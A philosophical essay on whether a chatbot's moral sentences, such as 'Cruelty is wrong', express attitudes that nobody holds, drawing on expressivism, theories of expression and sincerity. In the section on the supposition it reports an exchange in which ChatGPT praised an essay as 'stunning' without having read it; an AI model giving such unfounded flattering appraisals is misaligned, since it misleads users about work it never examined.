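# Whether a moral sentence written by a machine expresses an attitude that nobody holds

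## Expressivism and the question raised by a machine's moral sentence

Expressivism is the view that a moral sentence such as "Cruelty is wrong" gets its meaning from the non-cognitive attitude it expresses. That attitude is something like dislike of cruelty, or an intention to avoid and oppose it, rather than a belief about how things are. The view belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with what people are doing when they make moral claims, not with which claims they should make. It took shape in the 1930s, when moral sentences came only from people, who have attitudes to express.

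Suppose a user tells a chatbot that some boys have been tormenting a cat, asks whether it matters, and gets a reply containing the sentence "Cruelty is wrong." Such replies are routine. *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (2026) tested four language models on requests to judge everyday situations, and all four complied, fully or partly, every time. Three mostly offered perspective without a verdict, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit opinion in about 65% of its replies.

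If expressivists are right, the chatbot's sentence "Cruelty is wrong" expresses disapproval of cruelty. But perhaps the model disapproves of nothing and nobody behind it holds that attitude either. Then the expressivist seems to have two bad options. One is to say that the sentence expresses disapproval that nobody has. The other is to say that it expresses no disapproval, in which case it lacks its ordinary meaning and the user who read it as plain English misunderstood it.

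Philosophers have been drawn to both options. Lu's *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) argues that expressivist theories fit the moral judgments of a future AI badly, because such a system could reason about morality without having emotions or desires. On the second option, Stone and Stojnić's *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) describes a long tradition which holds that words mean something on a given occasion only if a speaker intends to communicate with them. Stone and Stojnić reject that requirement, but many philosophers accept it and conclude that chatbot text only looks meaningful.

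The dilemma depends on treating two claims as one. The first is that, by the conventions of English, "Cruelty is wrong" expresses disapproval, whoever utters it. The second is a claim about a speaker, that somebody has the disapproval. "Disapproval that nobody has" sounds contradictory only if the first claim implies the second.

### Three accounts of "Cruelty is wrong"

Cognitivists say that the sentence expresses a belief about cruelty and is truth-apt, meaning it can be true or false. Some cognitivists, called error theorists, think that all such sentences are false.

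Subjectivists are cognitivists who think moral beliefs are about the speaker's own attitudes. On their account, "Cruelty is wrong" reports that the speaker disapproves of cruelty, and it is true when the speaker does.

Expressivists agree that disapproval is what matters and deny that the sentence reports it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* has a homely illustration: a person can express dislike by saying "I dislike this", or by booing. Someone who boos says nothing about their own state of mind, and yet the dislike comes across. ("Disapproval" is only a label here. English may have no exact word for the attitude that goes with "wrong", as Schroeder (2008), in *Expression for Expressivists*, points out.)

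A. J. Ayer held in 1936 that "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states no more than "You stole that money", and adds disapproval in the way a tone of horror would. In 1937, C. L. Stevenson argued that moral words have an "emotive meaning", a tendency to arouse and vent feeling that they acquire through the history of their use. In his quasi-realism, Simon Blackburn tries to show how people expressing attitudes can still be entitled to talk of moral truth. Allan Gibbard developed expressivism into a systematic theory of meaning. He took the attitude to be acceptance of norms in 1990, and a state of planning, akin to intention, in 2003.

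Ayer's account of moral language already contains both halves of the machine problem. He spoke of a speaker evincing disapproval, which requires a speaker who disapproves. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* also quotes him imagining that "is wrong" is replaced by exclamation marks whose shape and thickness show the feeling "by a suitable convention", and a convention can be in force when the feeling is absent. The encyclopedia's own example turns "Lying is wrong" into "Lying!!"

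The same encyclopedia divides modern expressivism into two theses: moral claims express non-cognitive states, and those states give the claims their meaning. A machine's moral sentence raises a problem for the second thesis, because if the state supplies the meaning, a sentence with no state behind it seems to have no meaning. *Precis of moral fictionalism* gives some reason for caution. It is a psychological claim that moral judgment is a non-cognitive attitude and a semantic claim that public moral utterances express that attitude, and neither claim entails the other. On the worrying description of a chatbot, it produces the utterance without the judgment.

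### Expressing, reporting and the parity thesis

Why insist that the sentence does not report? Because subjectivism, which says that it does, runs into two troubles.

The first is the modal problem. According to subjectivism, a speaker who says "Stealing is wrong" speaks truly exactly when that speaker disapproves of stealing. So "If I didn't disapprove of stealing, it wouldn't be wrong" is equivalent to "If I didn't disapprove of stealing, I wouldn't disapprove of stealing." The second sentence is trivially true whoever says it, so the first would have to be true as well. But nobody can make stealing acceptable by ceasing to disapprove of it.

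The second is the disagreement problem. Sally says that murder is wrong and Jim says that it isn't. The easy version of the complaint is that, according to subjectivism, they are only describing their own minds and so don't disagree. A subjectivist can reply that their attitudes clash. The hard version, which Schroeder presses, is that Sally cannot call Jim's claim false. If Jim reported his own attitude correctly, Sally has to grant that he spoke truly while insisting that murder is wrong.

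A chatbot makes this worse. If it has no attitudes, and "Cruelty is wrong" reports the speaker's disapproval, then its sentence is false. A user who hates cruelty would have to reply that cruelty is indeed wrong but that the chatbot spoke falsely in saying so, which is a strange reply. If the chatbot's sentence is defective, the defect is probably not that it falsely reports the chatbot's feelings.

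"Grass is green" expresses a belief, and "I believe that grass is green" reports that belief. If the two sentences meant the same thing, grass would stop being green if the speaker stopped believing it was, and two people who disagreed about its colour could both be right. Expressivists try to avoid the same two problems for moral sentences by proposing that "Stealing is wrong" and "I disapprove of stealing" differ in the same way. *Does Expressivism Have Subjectivist Consequences?* (Schroeder 2010) calls this proposal the "parity thesis": "Stealing is wrong" stands to disapproval of stealing exactly as "Grass is green" stands to the belief that grass is green. If the thesis holds, whatever stops the colour of grass from depending on what people believe also stops the wrongness of stealing from depending on what they disapprove of.

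The argument is clever, partly because it does not depend on any account of what expressing is. Schroeder's earlier paper treats the lack of such an account as a problem still to be solved. "Express" has several senses, not all of which would suit the expressivist's purpose, and Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit have objected that expressing an attitude turns out to be reporting it. Parity, as Schroeder reads it, also commits expressivists to the contentious view that an ordinary sentence such as "Grass is green" gets its content from the belief it expresses.

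The thesis implies that if a machine's "Cruelty is wrong" is meaningless because the machine lacks the attitude, its "Grass is green" should be meaningless when it lacks the belief. Lu partly recognizes this, adding that standard cognitivism may also suit machines badly, since they may have no beliefs in the human sense. So the dilemma is not obviously a special problem for expressivists. Anyone who accepts that a chatbot's "Madrid is the capital of Spain" (Stone and Stojnić's example) has its usual meaning needs to explain why the moral sentence should be different.

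A cognitivist can explain the meaning of "Grass is green" by the conditions under which it is true, without mentioning belief. Hybrid expressivists, who hold that moral sentences express an attitude and also have ordinary descriptive content, can appeal to the descriptive content. A pure expressivist, who holds that the attitude is all there is to the meaning, has to explain how a sentence can remain connected to disapproval when the disapproval is missing.

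Expressivists already have to explain how people can use moral words without having the attitudes those words usually express. A person can sincerely say "If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong" without disapproving of lying. Yet "lying is wrong" must mean the same inside the conditional as it does alone, or we couldn't validly combine the two sentences to infer that getting your little brother to lie is wrong. This is the Frege–Geach problem, named after Gottlob Frege and Peter Geach. Blackburn and Gibbard respond by assigning a state of mind to the whole conditional and building it out of the states that go with its parts. If that works, the words keep their meaning when someone who lacks the attitude uses them. But this solves only part of the problem a chatbot raises, because a person who utters the conditional still has some state of mind for the whole sentence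 to express.

### Sentences, tokens and acts

C. S. Peirce observed in 1906 that a printed page holds about twenty *the*s, although English has only one word "the". Liebesman explains in *Types and Tokens* that the one word is a type and the twenty are tokens of it, each with its own place and time. Likewise, the sentence "Cruelty is wrong" is a type that a great many people have used, and the line of characters on the user's screen is one token of it.

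People use tokens to perform speech acts such as asserting, promising, warning and asking, but a token can also occur without a speech act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives two examples. Someone who mutters "I hereby promise to climb the Eiffel Tower" while asleep has not made a promise. In the other example, someone in a windowless room says "It's raining" to test a microphone. The words are true because it happens to be raining, but the speaker hasn't asserted anything.

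These cases help show what each of the two claims is about. If convention ties "Cruelty is wrong" to disapproval, it ties the sentence type to it, while the disapproving, if there is any, is done by whoever performs an act with a token of that type. Bar-On, in *Expression and Meaning*, draws a related distinction between expressive acts and their products. A further question is whether the machine's token has the meaning of its type. The sleeper's and the microphone tester's tokens seem to, but both people learned English among other speakers and could have meant what they said. The comparison will therefore not persuade someone who denies that chatbots produce real English.

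### Where the machine's token comes from

A language model is a large numerical function. It takes in the text so far, including the user's question and any instructions from the developer, and returns a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next. Engineers call these pieces tokens, a usage unrelated to Peirce's. A program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the function again. When it produces the sentence "Cruelty is wrong", it therefore picks "Cruelty" before it picks "wrong". Many current systems also generate intermediate text in this way before the reply. In training, developers first adjust the numbers inside the function until it is good at predicting an enormous body of human writing. Later, as Stone and Stojnić describe, people rate sample replies, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers adjust the first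 model to produce replies that score well.

A chatbot can tell a user that cruelty is wrong without anyone having decided that this user should hear it. A bank's form letter is different because its designers decided what it would convey, and it is natural to treat the letter as a statement by the bank. Stone and Stojnić argue that a chatbot's sentences do not get their meaning from its designers in this way, since the designers chose neither the content nor the words.

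### The supposition

None of this shows that the model has no attitudes. Lu calls the moral statements of current models mere token predictions that serve ends such as user satisfaction. But prediction is the model's task, and knowing the task doesn't tell us what happens inside a system that has become good at it. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which researchers used a simple linear test to detect broad categories of moral concern in a model's internal activity, most clearly in the middle layers of the network. This falls well short of showing disapproval, since a system might classify an act as cruel without minding cruelty, but it makes it premature to deny outright that the model has attitudes.

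Stone and Stojnić discuss evidence that points the opposite way. In 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg gave ChatGPT a link to one of her essays, and it called the piece "stunning" without having retrieved the text. The word normally expresses a speaker's taste, but here it was not based on any appraisal of the essay. One such exchange cannot show that every evaluative sentence from every model is produced this way.

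Attitude-free output is a sentence that a system produces when neither the system nor anyone behind it holds the attitude in question. That nobody holds the attitude is an assumption, not a finding. If a model turns out to disapprove of cruelty, the assumption is false of that model, and its sentence condemning cruelty is no more puzzling than a person's would be.

Dogkas, in *Trustworthy AI and Mechanical Expressivism*, agrees that models have no attitudes of their own, but holds that their moral output expresses a statistical average of the attitudes in their training data. The attitude would then belong, in a sense, to the people who wrote that data. But averaging the writings of people who condemn a practice and people who enjoy it may produce a lukewarm disapproval that none of them feels. The words "anyone behind it" in the supposition exclude these writers too, so far as they count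 as standing behind the sentence, along with the raters and the engineers.

When a chatbot says that cruelty is wrong, it is somewhat hard to imagine that nobody holds the attitude expressed, since nearly everyone who has worked on a chatbot presumably disapproves of cruelty. It is easier to imagine with a more ordinary example. If a user asks about a hand-knitted scarf from an aunt, and the model replies that it would be wrong to unravel it for the wool, quite possibly nobody at the company, and nobody who rated the model's sample replies, has ever had a view about that.

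## What it can mean to express an attitude

A smile can express happiness, a guest who says "Thanks" expresses gratitude, and the word "ouch" expresses pain. These are different relations. A smile cannot express a person's happiness unless the person is happy, but "ouch" is a word for expressing pain even in a dictionary. So anyone who asks whether a model's "Cruelty is wrong" expresses disapproval has to say which relation they mean.

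Wayne Davis's *Meaning, Expression and Thought* (2002) distinguishes three uses of "express". The look on someone's face expresses fear, the word "fear" expresses the idea of fear, and a person who says "I'm afraid" expresses fear. Only the person does so intentionally. Mitchell Green, another philosopher of language, has a stricter notion of self-expression, on which a frightened look counts only if looks of that kind exist to inform others. That makes four senses: the evidential expression of the look, the conventional expression of words, the speaker's indication, and Green's psychological expression.

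### Expressing a state one is in

Psychological expression is the showing of an attitude by someone who has it. Green gave an exact version in the book *Self-Expression* (2007), and Witek (2021), in *Self-Expression in Speech Acts*, quotes the definition. A person expresses her state if and only if she is in that state and some behaviour of hers both shows and signals it. To show a state is to make it knowable to a suitable observer. A signal is a feature that conveys information and that evolution, or some designer, shaped for conveying it. (The 2007 definition covered only states open to introspection, a restriction Green later dropped.)

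Under the signalling condition, a shiver does not express being cold. It shows that someone is cold, but its function is to generate heat. Sweating fails the condition in the same way. Whether blushing meets it is an open question, because blushing may have evolved to signal to others that the blusher knows she has broken a social norm.

Critics of Green imagined a brain scanner that detects fear. Someone who hands over the printout of her scan has shown her fear and perhaps signalled it, but it sounds wrong to say she has expressed it. Green (2019) replied in *From Signaling and Expression to Conversation and Fiction* by adding that the behaviour must be appropriate to the kind of state expressed. Expressing an emotion usually requires behaviour that makes it perceptible. But a convention can take the place of such behaviour, and Green allows that a slur may express contempt through its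 conventional meaning, without a sneer or contemptuous tone.

Evidential expression also requires the state, but not the design. A feature of someone's face or behaviour evidentially expresses a state when the state causes it in a way that makes it a reliable sign of the state, as an unforced smile is a sign of happiness. Davis points out that "His demeanor expressed fear but he was not afraid" is a contradiction. The person need not intend anything or follow any convention, though she may do both. A woman who shouts "Yahoo!" for joy does so on purpose and in English, but her shout is still a natural outcome of her joy.

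Evidence in the everyday sense is looser than this. Davis says, roughly, that one thing indicates another when a causal or statistical relation between them would give a well-placed observer reason to expect the second. Economic indicators can all point to a boom in the year of a crash. Likewise, a forced smile may be misleading evidence of happiness without evidentially expressing happiness.

### Expressing a state one may lack

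On Davis's account of what speakers do, a person needs an intention to express a state of mind, but need not be in that state. She expresses the state if and only if she performs an observable act as an indication that it is now occurring in her, without covertly faking an involuntary sign of it.

The parts of this definition are there to handle particular cases. Buying car insurance indicates a belief that driving is risky, but people who buy it do not normally express that belief, because they want the cover and are not trying to let anyone know what they think. If Alan asks Bob whether driving is risky, and Bob says "Watch" and buys a policy, Bob has expressed the belief. The condition about faking deals with a dinner guest who spits out his food so that the cook will think he gagged. He has imitated a reflex without expressing anything. But if the cook asks how the food is and the guest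 spits it out in obvious mimicry of gagging, he has expressed an opinion.

An act can express an attitude without really indicating anything. Davis imagines an operator who believes that pressing a red button indicates that he thinks the passing object is red. If he presses it when someone asks him the object's colour, he expresses his belief, even if the story he was told about the button was made up. The speaker also doesn't need to have the state he expresses. A philanderer who whispers "I love you" expresses love even though he feels none.

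Green and Davis also differ over sincere speakers. A defendant who truthfully declares "I am innocent" has expressed a belief, though perhaps nobody in the courtroom can tell whether he holds it. On Green's account, he has expressed his belief only if his words make it knowable to a suitable observer. Davis (2008), in *Expressing, meaning, showing, and intending to indicate*, denies that self-expression always involves showing and treats the intention to indicate as central.

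Eriksson (2009), in *Straight talk*, uses a pronoun to mark the difference between expressing a state one has and expressing one that may be absent. "Sam is expressing his gratitude" presupposes that Sam is grateful, while "Sam is expressing gratitude" leaves it open. (Confusingly, Eriksson calls Davis's notion of speaker expression "evidential", a word Davis keeps for signs that do require the state.)

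Green distinguishes expressing a state from being expressive of it. Witek (2021), in *The Origins of Meaning and the Nature of Speech Acts*, illustrates the distinction with a sneer. A sneer expresses contempt when the person feels contempt. It can be expressive of contempt whatever the person feels, because it is the face that contemptuous people typically make. Things without minds can be expressive too, and Green (2016), in *Expressing, Showing and Representing*, mentions exuberant paintings and melancholy wind.

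Calling the model's sentence expressive of disapproval is not enough, because Green explicitly sets aside the way that words and sentences express their contents, and Eriksson complains that Green leaves the relation between expressing and being expressive "much in the dark". A melancholy wind reminds people of sadness, perhaps by how it sounds, but the word "wrong" does not sound like disapproval. If it has a connection with disapproval, English speakers had to learn it.

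Conventional expression is a relation of that learned kind. A word or sentence conventionally expresses an attitude when the rules of the language pair it with that attitude, whoever utters it. Martinich (2003), in *Meaning, Expression, and Thought*, reports that Davis defines a convention as a regularity that is "socially useful, self-perpetuating, and arbitrary". What a word expresses depends on how earlier speakers used it, and the current speaker's intentions cannot change that. Davis notes that many English sentences express thoughts that nobody has ever used them to express.

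That remark is about thoughts, and attitudes might be different. Eriksson gives "Sorry" as an example of a word tied to an attitude. It gives hearers a reason to think that the speaker feels regret, even if the speaker did not say it to indicate regret. People may have originally used the word with that aim, and the practice may then have become independent of it. Eriksson calls this view of words plausible but controversial, and philosophers disagree about what it takes for a rule linking a word to an attitude to be in force.

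Bar-On would resist the claim that the sentence "Cruelty is wrong" itself expresses disapproval. On her view people express states of mind and sentences express propositions. The sentence expresses the proposition that cruelty is wrong, and disapproval is expressed only when somebody uses the sentence to make a moral claim. Yet she also says that nobody has mastered "Yuck" without recognizing that it functions to express disgust. That looks very like a conventional tie between a word and a state of mind, so some words seem to have one. Expressivists and their opponents disagree about whether "wrong" is one of those words, and examples like "Sorry" and "Yuck" cannot settle the question.

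### Six cases

The four senses give different results when applied to the same examples, provided the details stay fixed. A bored guest yawns involuntarily. Later, an aunt gives him a jumper he does not want, and he says "Thanks" so that she will think him grateful. A calm actor says "Damn you!" on stage. A printed sign in a park reads "Littering is wrong". A parrot that has picked up the sound says "Boo" without disapproving of anything. A model produces "Cruelty is wrong" as attitude-free output.

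| Case and state | Psychological expression | Evidential expression | Speaker's indication | Conventional expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yawn: boredom | Only if yawns exist partly to convey boredom | Yes | No | No |
| Dutiful "Thanks": gratitude | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Actor's "Damn you!": anger | No | No | No | Yes |
| Sign, "Littering is wrong": disapproval | Not by the sign, perhaps by whoever put it up | Only if someone's disapproval led to the sign | Not by the sign, perhaps by whoever put it up | Yes, if expressivists are right about "wrong" |
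| Parrot's "Boo": disapproval | No | No | No | Yes, if the noise counts as the English word |
| Model's "Cruelty is wrong": disapproval | No, by supposition | No, by supposition | Only if the model can intend to indicate an attitude | Yes, if the output counts as English and expressivists are right about "wrong" |

The actor's row separates convention from everything else. Davis discusses the shower scene in *Psycho*, where the look on Marion Crane's face expresses fear but the look on Janet Leigh's does not, since Leigh was not afraid. Similarly, when an angry character says "Damn you!", the actor is not trying to indicate anger of his own. Still, the audience could not follow the scene without knowing what English speakers use "Damn you!" to express. The words keep their conventional connection with anger on stage, even if nobody there is angry.

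The parrot is a harder case. Davis considers vervet monkeys, which give one bark for an eagle and a different one for a leopard. The eagle bark clearly indicates that the monkey is aware of an eagle, but Davis hesitates to say that the monkey expresses a belief, because there is too little evidence that it is trying to indicate what it believes. There is less reason to say that the parrot expresses an attitude, because its "Boo" is not even a sign of disapproval. It might be a sign that the bird wants a nut. Only its resemblance to an English word connects the noise with disapproval, and that may not be enough.

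The model differs from both the sign and the parrot. Somebody chose the words on the sign and may have put it up to indicate disapproval of littering. The sign still expresses whatever its sentence expresses in English after that person moves away or dies, but someone once meant it. Nobody chose the model's sentence in that way. Unlike a parrot that says "Boo", though, the model produces new English sentences that fit what a user has just asked. The comparison with the sign supports the claim that a sentence can express an attitude that the object displaying it lacks, but not the claim that a sentence needs no author.

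The model's entry under speaker's indication is conditional because supposing that nobody has the disapproval does not rule out an intention to indicate it. A swindler, for example, can intend to seem disapproving of fraud while lacking all disapproval of it. If models have no intentions either, the model does not indicate disapproval, but that is a further supposition.

### The objection that insincere words only purport to express

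Eriksson holds that, on a weaker notion of expression, people can express a state they do not have. In Eriksson's view, someone who objects that the guest's "Thanks" does not express gratitude but only purports to overlooks this notion. Witek uses the same verb about faces, saying that an insincere scowl only "appears or purports" to express anger.

As it stands, the reply will not persuade the objector, who doubts that the weaker notion deserves to be called expression. But Eriksson's discussion of sincerity supplies a better argument. According to the standard view, which goes back to John Searle among others, a speech act is sincere if and only if the speaker has the state that the act expresses. If nobody could express a state without having it, every expression of gratitude would automatically be sincere, and the condition would exclude nothing. Philosophers who want to explain insincerity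 therefore need some relation between an ungrateful person's "Thanks" and gratitude. They need one for moral speech too, since people can say "Cruelty is wrong" without minding cruelty.

The objector can accept all this and still say that speakers express only states they have. On the amended view, a speech act is sincere if and only if the speaker has the state that the act *purports* to express. The theory of sincerity otherwise stays the same, which suggests that the dispute is mostly about the word "express".

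Suppose we accept the objector's wording and say that a sentence "purports to express" an attitude. English conventions determine that "Thanks" purports to express gratitude, even when the guest who says it is ungrateful. An expressivist can likewise say that "Cruelty is wrong" has its meaning because of the attitude it purports to express, whether the sentence appears in a sermon or on the user's screen. It is still a further claim that somebody disapproves of cruelty. The objector's wording gives some protection against a bad inference, because "this sentence expresses disapproval" invites the question "whose?" more than "this sentence purports to express disapproval" does.

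"Purports" has drawbacks too. It may suggest that somebody must do the purporting, which would again be a problem for a machine's sentence, but in ordinary usage a document can purport to be a will whatever anyone now intends by it. The verb may also suggest that "Thanks" contains a claim about the speaker's feelings, which is false when the speaker is ungrateful. An expressivist has to reject that reading because it turns the expression of gratitude into a report.

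### Mechanical expressivism

Dogkas's "mechanical expressivism", the view that models express a statistical average of human attitudes, seems to imply that a model's moral sentence does express an attitude. Dogkas writes that models are "mathematically expressing" an average of the attitudes in their training data, and calls them statistical mirrors. But he also writes that a model's output "merely simulates the expression of evaluative attitudes", and he puts quotation marks around "attitudes" when he attributes them to the model. Simulating the expression of an attitude is different from expressing an average attitude, and Dogkas does not choose between the two.

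Dogkas describes a causal route from people's attitudes, through their writing and the training process, to the model's output. He cannot mean psychological expression by the model, since he denies that it has any inner life. If the route is reliable, the output is evidence about those people. That claim is evidential, and it could well be false. Models might reproduce the attitudes of unusually prolific writers, or of the people who rated sample replies. Dogkas himself thinks that training on ratings pushes answers toward a safe consensus, which gives some reason to doubt that the result is a plain average of the training data.

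One can test such claims by comparing answers. *Differences in the Moral Foundations* (2025) gave leading models 116 short moral scenarios and compared their judgments with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans who had taken the same survey. A close match would be some evidence that models track the sample's attitudes, though the sample is a different population from the people who wrote the models' training text.

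The result of such a comparison would not bear on what "wrong" conventionally expresses. Suppose developers trained a model on the writings of people who delight in cruelty, then adjusted it until it reliably produced "Cruelty is wrong". That sentence would be very poor evidence of the writers' attitudes, but it would still be the English sentence that expressivists pair with disapproval. Or suppose a model trained on ordinary humane writing picks an unlikely word and produces "Cruelty is fine". The average attitude to cruelty in its training data is disapproval, but nobody would say that "Cruelty is fine" expresses disapproval in English.

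The two claims are easy to confuse because they are usually both true. Most people who write that cruelty is wrong do disapprove of it, which may help explain both why the word "wrong" is connected with disapproval and why a model's output carries information about human attitudes. Dogkas also starts from Ayer's view that moral words add no factual content, whoever uses them, and compares this with the lack of moral facts in machine-generated text. But if Ayer is right, a bishop's moral sentences lack factual content too, so the lack doesn't come from the statistical origin of the model's sentences.

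Read as a claim about evidence, mechanical expressivism does not establish that a model's output expresses an attitude. A poll finding that 80% of adults disapprove of fox hunting is good evidence of disapproval, but the figure "80%" does not express anyone's disapproval. Similarly, the printout from Green's brain scanner reveals fear without expressing it. And if the model's output corresponds to an average that no individual holds, strictly speaking it is not a sign of any attitude, only of how a great many attitudes are distributed.

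## Lies and insincerity in moral speech

Someone can say "Thanks" for an unwanted jumper without being grateful. Expressivists need to explain how someone can similarly call an act wrong without disapproving of it. This is harder for them because, on their view, the attitude gives a moral sentence its meaning. Suppose a government minister who does not mind bribery announces that bribery is wrong. Expressivists must say whether the sentence means what it would mean if an honest colleague said it and, if so, whether it expresses disapproval that the minister lacks.

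Schroeder gives two arguments that expressivists must allow a sentence to express a state its speaker is not in. Both target the causal account of expression, according to which an utterance expresses a state of mind only if that state causes it in the right way. Schroeder reads Ayer as holding this view about moral exclamations, and finds a hint of it in Blackburn's remark that people who assert values "voice" their states of mind. Ordinary usage also gives the account some support, since whether a grimace expresses agony or ecstasy seems to depend on which one the person feels.

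### The argument from lying

Suppose a landlord tells a tenant "The boiler is safe", knowing that it isn't. The argument then goes like this:

1. The landlord's lie has the same content as a sincere assertion of the same sentence.
2. A descriptive sentence such as "The boiler is safe" gets its content from the belief it expresses.
3. So the landlord's sentence expresses the belief that the boiler is safe, which the landlord does not have.
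4. Moral sentences express attitudes in the same sense in which descriptive sentences express beliefs.
5. So a moral sentence can express an attitude that its speaker does not have.

Premise 1 is hard to deny. If a plumber who has misread a gauge sincerely tells the tenant the same thing the landlord did, she comes to believe what the landlord wanted her to. An inspector can contradict both the plumber and the landlord by saying "No, it isn't." Schroeder's own reason is that liars usually say something false, and they do so because their sentences have the usual content.

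Premise 2 is the controversial one. Schroeder argues that pure expressivists must accept it because of how they explain the word "if". In their answer to the Frege–Geach problem, "if" combines the states of mind its clauses express into a state of mind for the whole sentence. But English has mixed conditionals, such as "If strangers are dangerous, then being friendly to strangers is wrong", whose first clause is purely descriptive. Unless "if" has at least four meanings, one for each combination of moral and descriptive clauses, descriptive clauses must also express states of mind. Those states are beliefs, and a purely descriptive conditional then gets its content from the belief that "if" forms out of them.

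That leaves simple sentences such as "The boiler is safe". The sentence has the same content as the belief it expresses, and this can hardly be a coincidence. A cognitivist can say that the sentence counts as expressing the belief because their contents match. Pure expressivists can't say this, because they want the attitude to explain what a moral sentence means, and they want "express" to mean the same thing for moral and descriptive sentences. So they have to say that the sentence gets its content from the belief.

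Anyone who rejects this picture of language can reject premise 2, and many philosophers of language would. For them, the argument proves nothing about the word "wrong". But it still shows what pure expressivists have to accept, and their view is the most threatened if a sentence cannot express an absent state.

A causal theorist might reject step 3 by arguing that most people who say "The boiler is safe" believe it, and that the sentence gets its content from their sincere utterances. The landlord can then use the sentence with that content without expressing the belief. This seems a reasonable account of how words get their meanings, but it ties the belief to the sentence rather than to each speaker who uses it, which is what conventional expression does. The causal theorist can still say that only sincere speakers "express" the belief, but has given up the claim that a sentence's meaning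 depends on its speaker's own state.

Schroeder also grants that it is natural to say that a liar only purports to express a belief and really expresses an intention to deceive. That may be right in some sense of "express", but it cannot be the sense that gives sentences their content. Otherwise the landlord's "The boiler is safe" would be about the landlord's plans, and the tenant could not show it to be false by having someone inspect the boiler.

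Schroeder sets aside the question of whether there are moral lies, since step 4, the parity thesis, extends the result from sentences about boilers to sentences about bribery. One can also argue for the result directly. A journalist who hears the minister say "Bribery is wrong" can add "If bribery is wrong, the minister should return the money" and conclude that he should return it. The inference is still valid when she learns that he didn't mean what he said. So the insincere sentence has its usual meaning, and according to a pure expressivist that meaning comes from disapproval.

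### "What Alexander said is true"

Schroeder's other argument concerns the words "true" and "false". Sally, who thinks that murder is wrong, has to be able to call Jim's denial false. Expressivists can allow for this with a minimalist account, on which "true" and "false" add very little to what a sentence means. In the simplest version, "It is true that murder is wrong" expresses the same state as "Murder is wrong", and "It is false that murder is wrong" expresses the same state as "Murder is not wrong".

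"True" is most useful when people endorse a claim without repeating it. Someone who trusts Alexander may say "What Alexander said is true" without knowing what he said. If he made a claim about Guatemala's GDP, she may have no view on the subject, or a conflicting one. If the simplest account of "true" is right, she has still expressed Alexander's belief, without holding it or knowing what it is. And if he said that bribery is wrong, she has expressed disapproval of bribery, even if she doesn't disapprove of it.

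This argument looks weaker than the one from lying. An expressivist could reply that the speaker expresses a more general state, roughly a readiness to agree with whatever Alexander turns out to have said. She does have that state, and the reply has precedent, since expressivists already assign conditionals a state of their own. But it requires an account of phrases like "whatever Alexander said". The example is still useful because, if Schroeder is right about it, a sentence can express a state that its speaker lacks even when she is honest.

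### Rules and regularities

Neither argument explains how a sentence stays connected with a state that the speaker lacks. Alston gives part of an explanation in *Expressing*, where he distinguishes rules from regularities. Tennis has a rule about where the server must stand. If a player serves from the wrong side, the serve does not count and the other players object, but the rule stays in force. Alston contrasts this with a habit of waving his arms whenever he hears a Mozart piano concerto. If he sits through one without moving, he breaks no rule and shows only that the habit has exceptions.

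Alston treats saying "I'm disgusted" as governed by rules, like tennis. When a foreigner who is learning English says it without feeling disgust, people explain what the sentence is for. When a fluent speaker does the same, they accuse him of being insincere or of not thinking about what he was saying. But when someone merely looks disgusted and isn't, people blame themselves for trusting a rough generalization, unless he was faking the look.

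"Bribery is wrong" seems to express a state of mind through a rule of language, not in the way a face expresses a feeling. When people discover that a minister who said it doesn't disapprove of bribery, they call him a hypocrite rather than conclude that the link between "wrong" and disapproval is looser than they had thought. But a cognitivist can explain the accusation in the same way, with a belief in place of disapproval, so it shows only that a rule links the sentence to *some* state of mind.

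It may also seem odd to call this a rule of language, because a liar's English is usually faultless. Schroeder suggests that expressivists could reply that liars do break the rules of the language, but deliberately, unlike the foreigner who breaks them by mistake.

### Searle's sincerity condition and its critics

In 1969 John Searle paired kinds of speech act with states of mind. Asserting something expresses a belief, asking someone to do something expresses a desire, promising expresses an intention, and thanking expresses gratitude. The act's sincerity condition is that the speaker is in the state it expresses.

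Nothing in this list is specifically moral. "Bribery is wrong" has the grammar of an assertion, so its sincerity condition is presumably the belief that bribery is wrong. An expressivist can agree and add that what people call a belief here is disapproval of bribery. On that view, the minister is insincere because he does not disapprove of bribery.

Searle's condition faces a problem with people who are mistaken about their own attitudes. Eriksson describes a man called Michael who wrongly believes that he likes cherries. Asked about his tastes, he says "Cherries, yummy". By Searle's condition he is not sincere, because he lacks the liking that his words express, yet he is doing his best to tell the truth about himself. Sara, by contrast, likes vanilla ice cream but believes that she dislikes it, and she wants to get into the factories to stop production. The guards admit only people who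 they think like vanilla, so she tells them "Vanilla ice-cream, yummy". By Searle's condition she is sincere, because she has the liking that she is trying to fake.

These cases led Ridge (2006), in *Sincerity and Expressivism*, to propose that people speak sincerely if and only if they think they are in whatever state they take their words to express. By this condition, Michael is sincere and Sara is not. The condition refers to what speakers take their words to express because people can also be wrong about what their words express. In Eriksson's example, Elvis thinks that "Sorry" expresses shame. After offending Priscilla, he feels ashamed but not regretful, and says "Sorry". The word really expresses regret, but he is sincere on Ridge's account because he believes he has the emotion he takes it to express.

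Eriksson notes that Ridge's account may exclude young children, who do not yet have the concept of a state of mind. Moral words raise a further question, since few people have a theory of what "wrong" expresses. Someone who says "Bribery is wrong" probably takes the sentence to express the thought that bribery is wrong, and believes that she has that thought. If expressivists are right, the thought *is* disapproval, though she would not describe it that way. A cognitivist philosopher who rejects that description can still be sincere if she believes that she has the thought.

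Ridge also distinguishes insincerity from mere non-sincerity, so a speech act can be neither sincere nor insincere. An example Eriksson takes from the philosopher Richard Moran may show why this distinction is useful. In an oral examination, a student repeats the lecturer's account of the causes of the American Civil War, which she finds unconvincing. Moran calls her insincere. Eriksson thinks the question of sincerity hardly arises, because the examiner wants to know whether she understood the lectures, and she isn't trying to inform or misinform him about her beliefs. A student who recites the lecturer's moral views in an ethics examination is in the same position.

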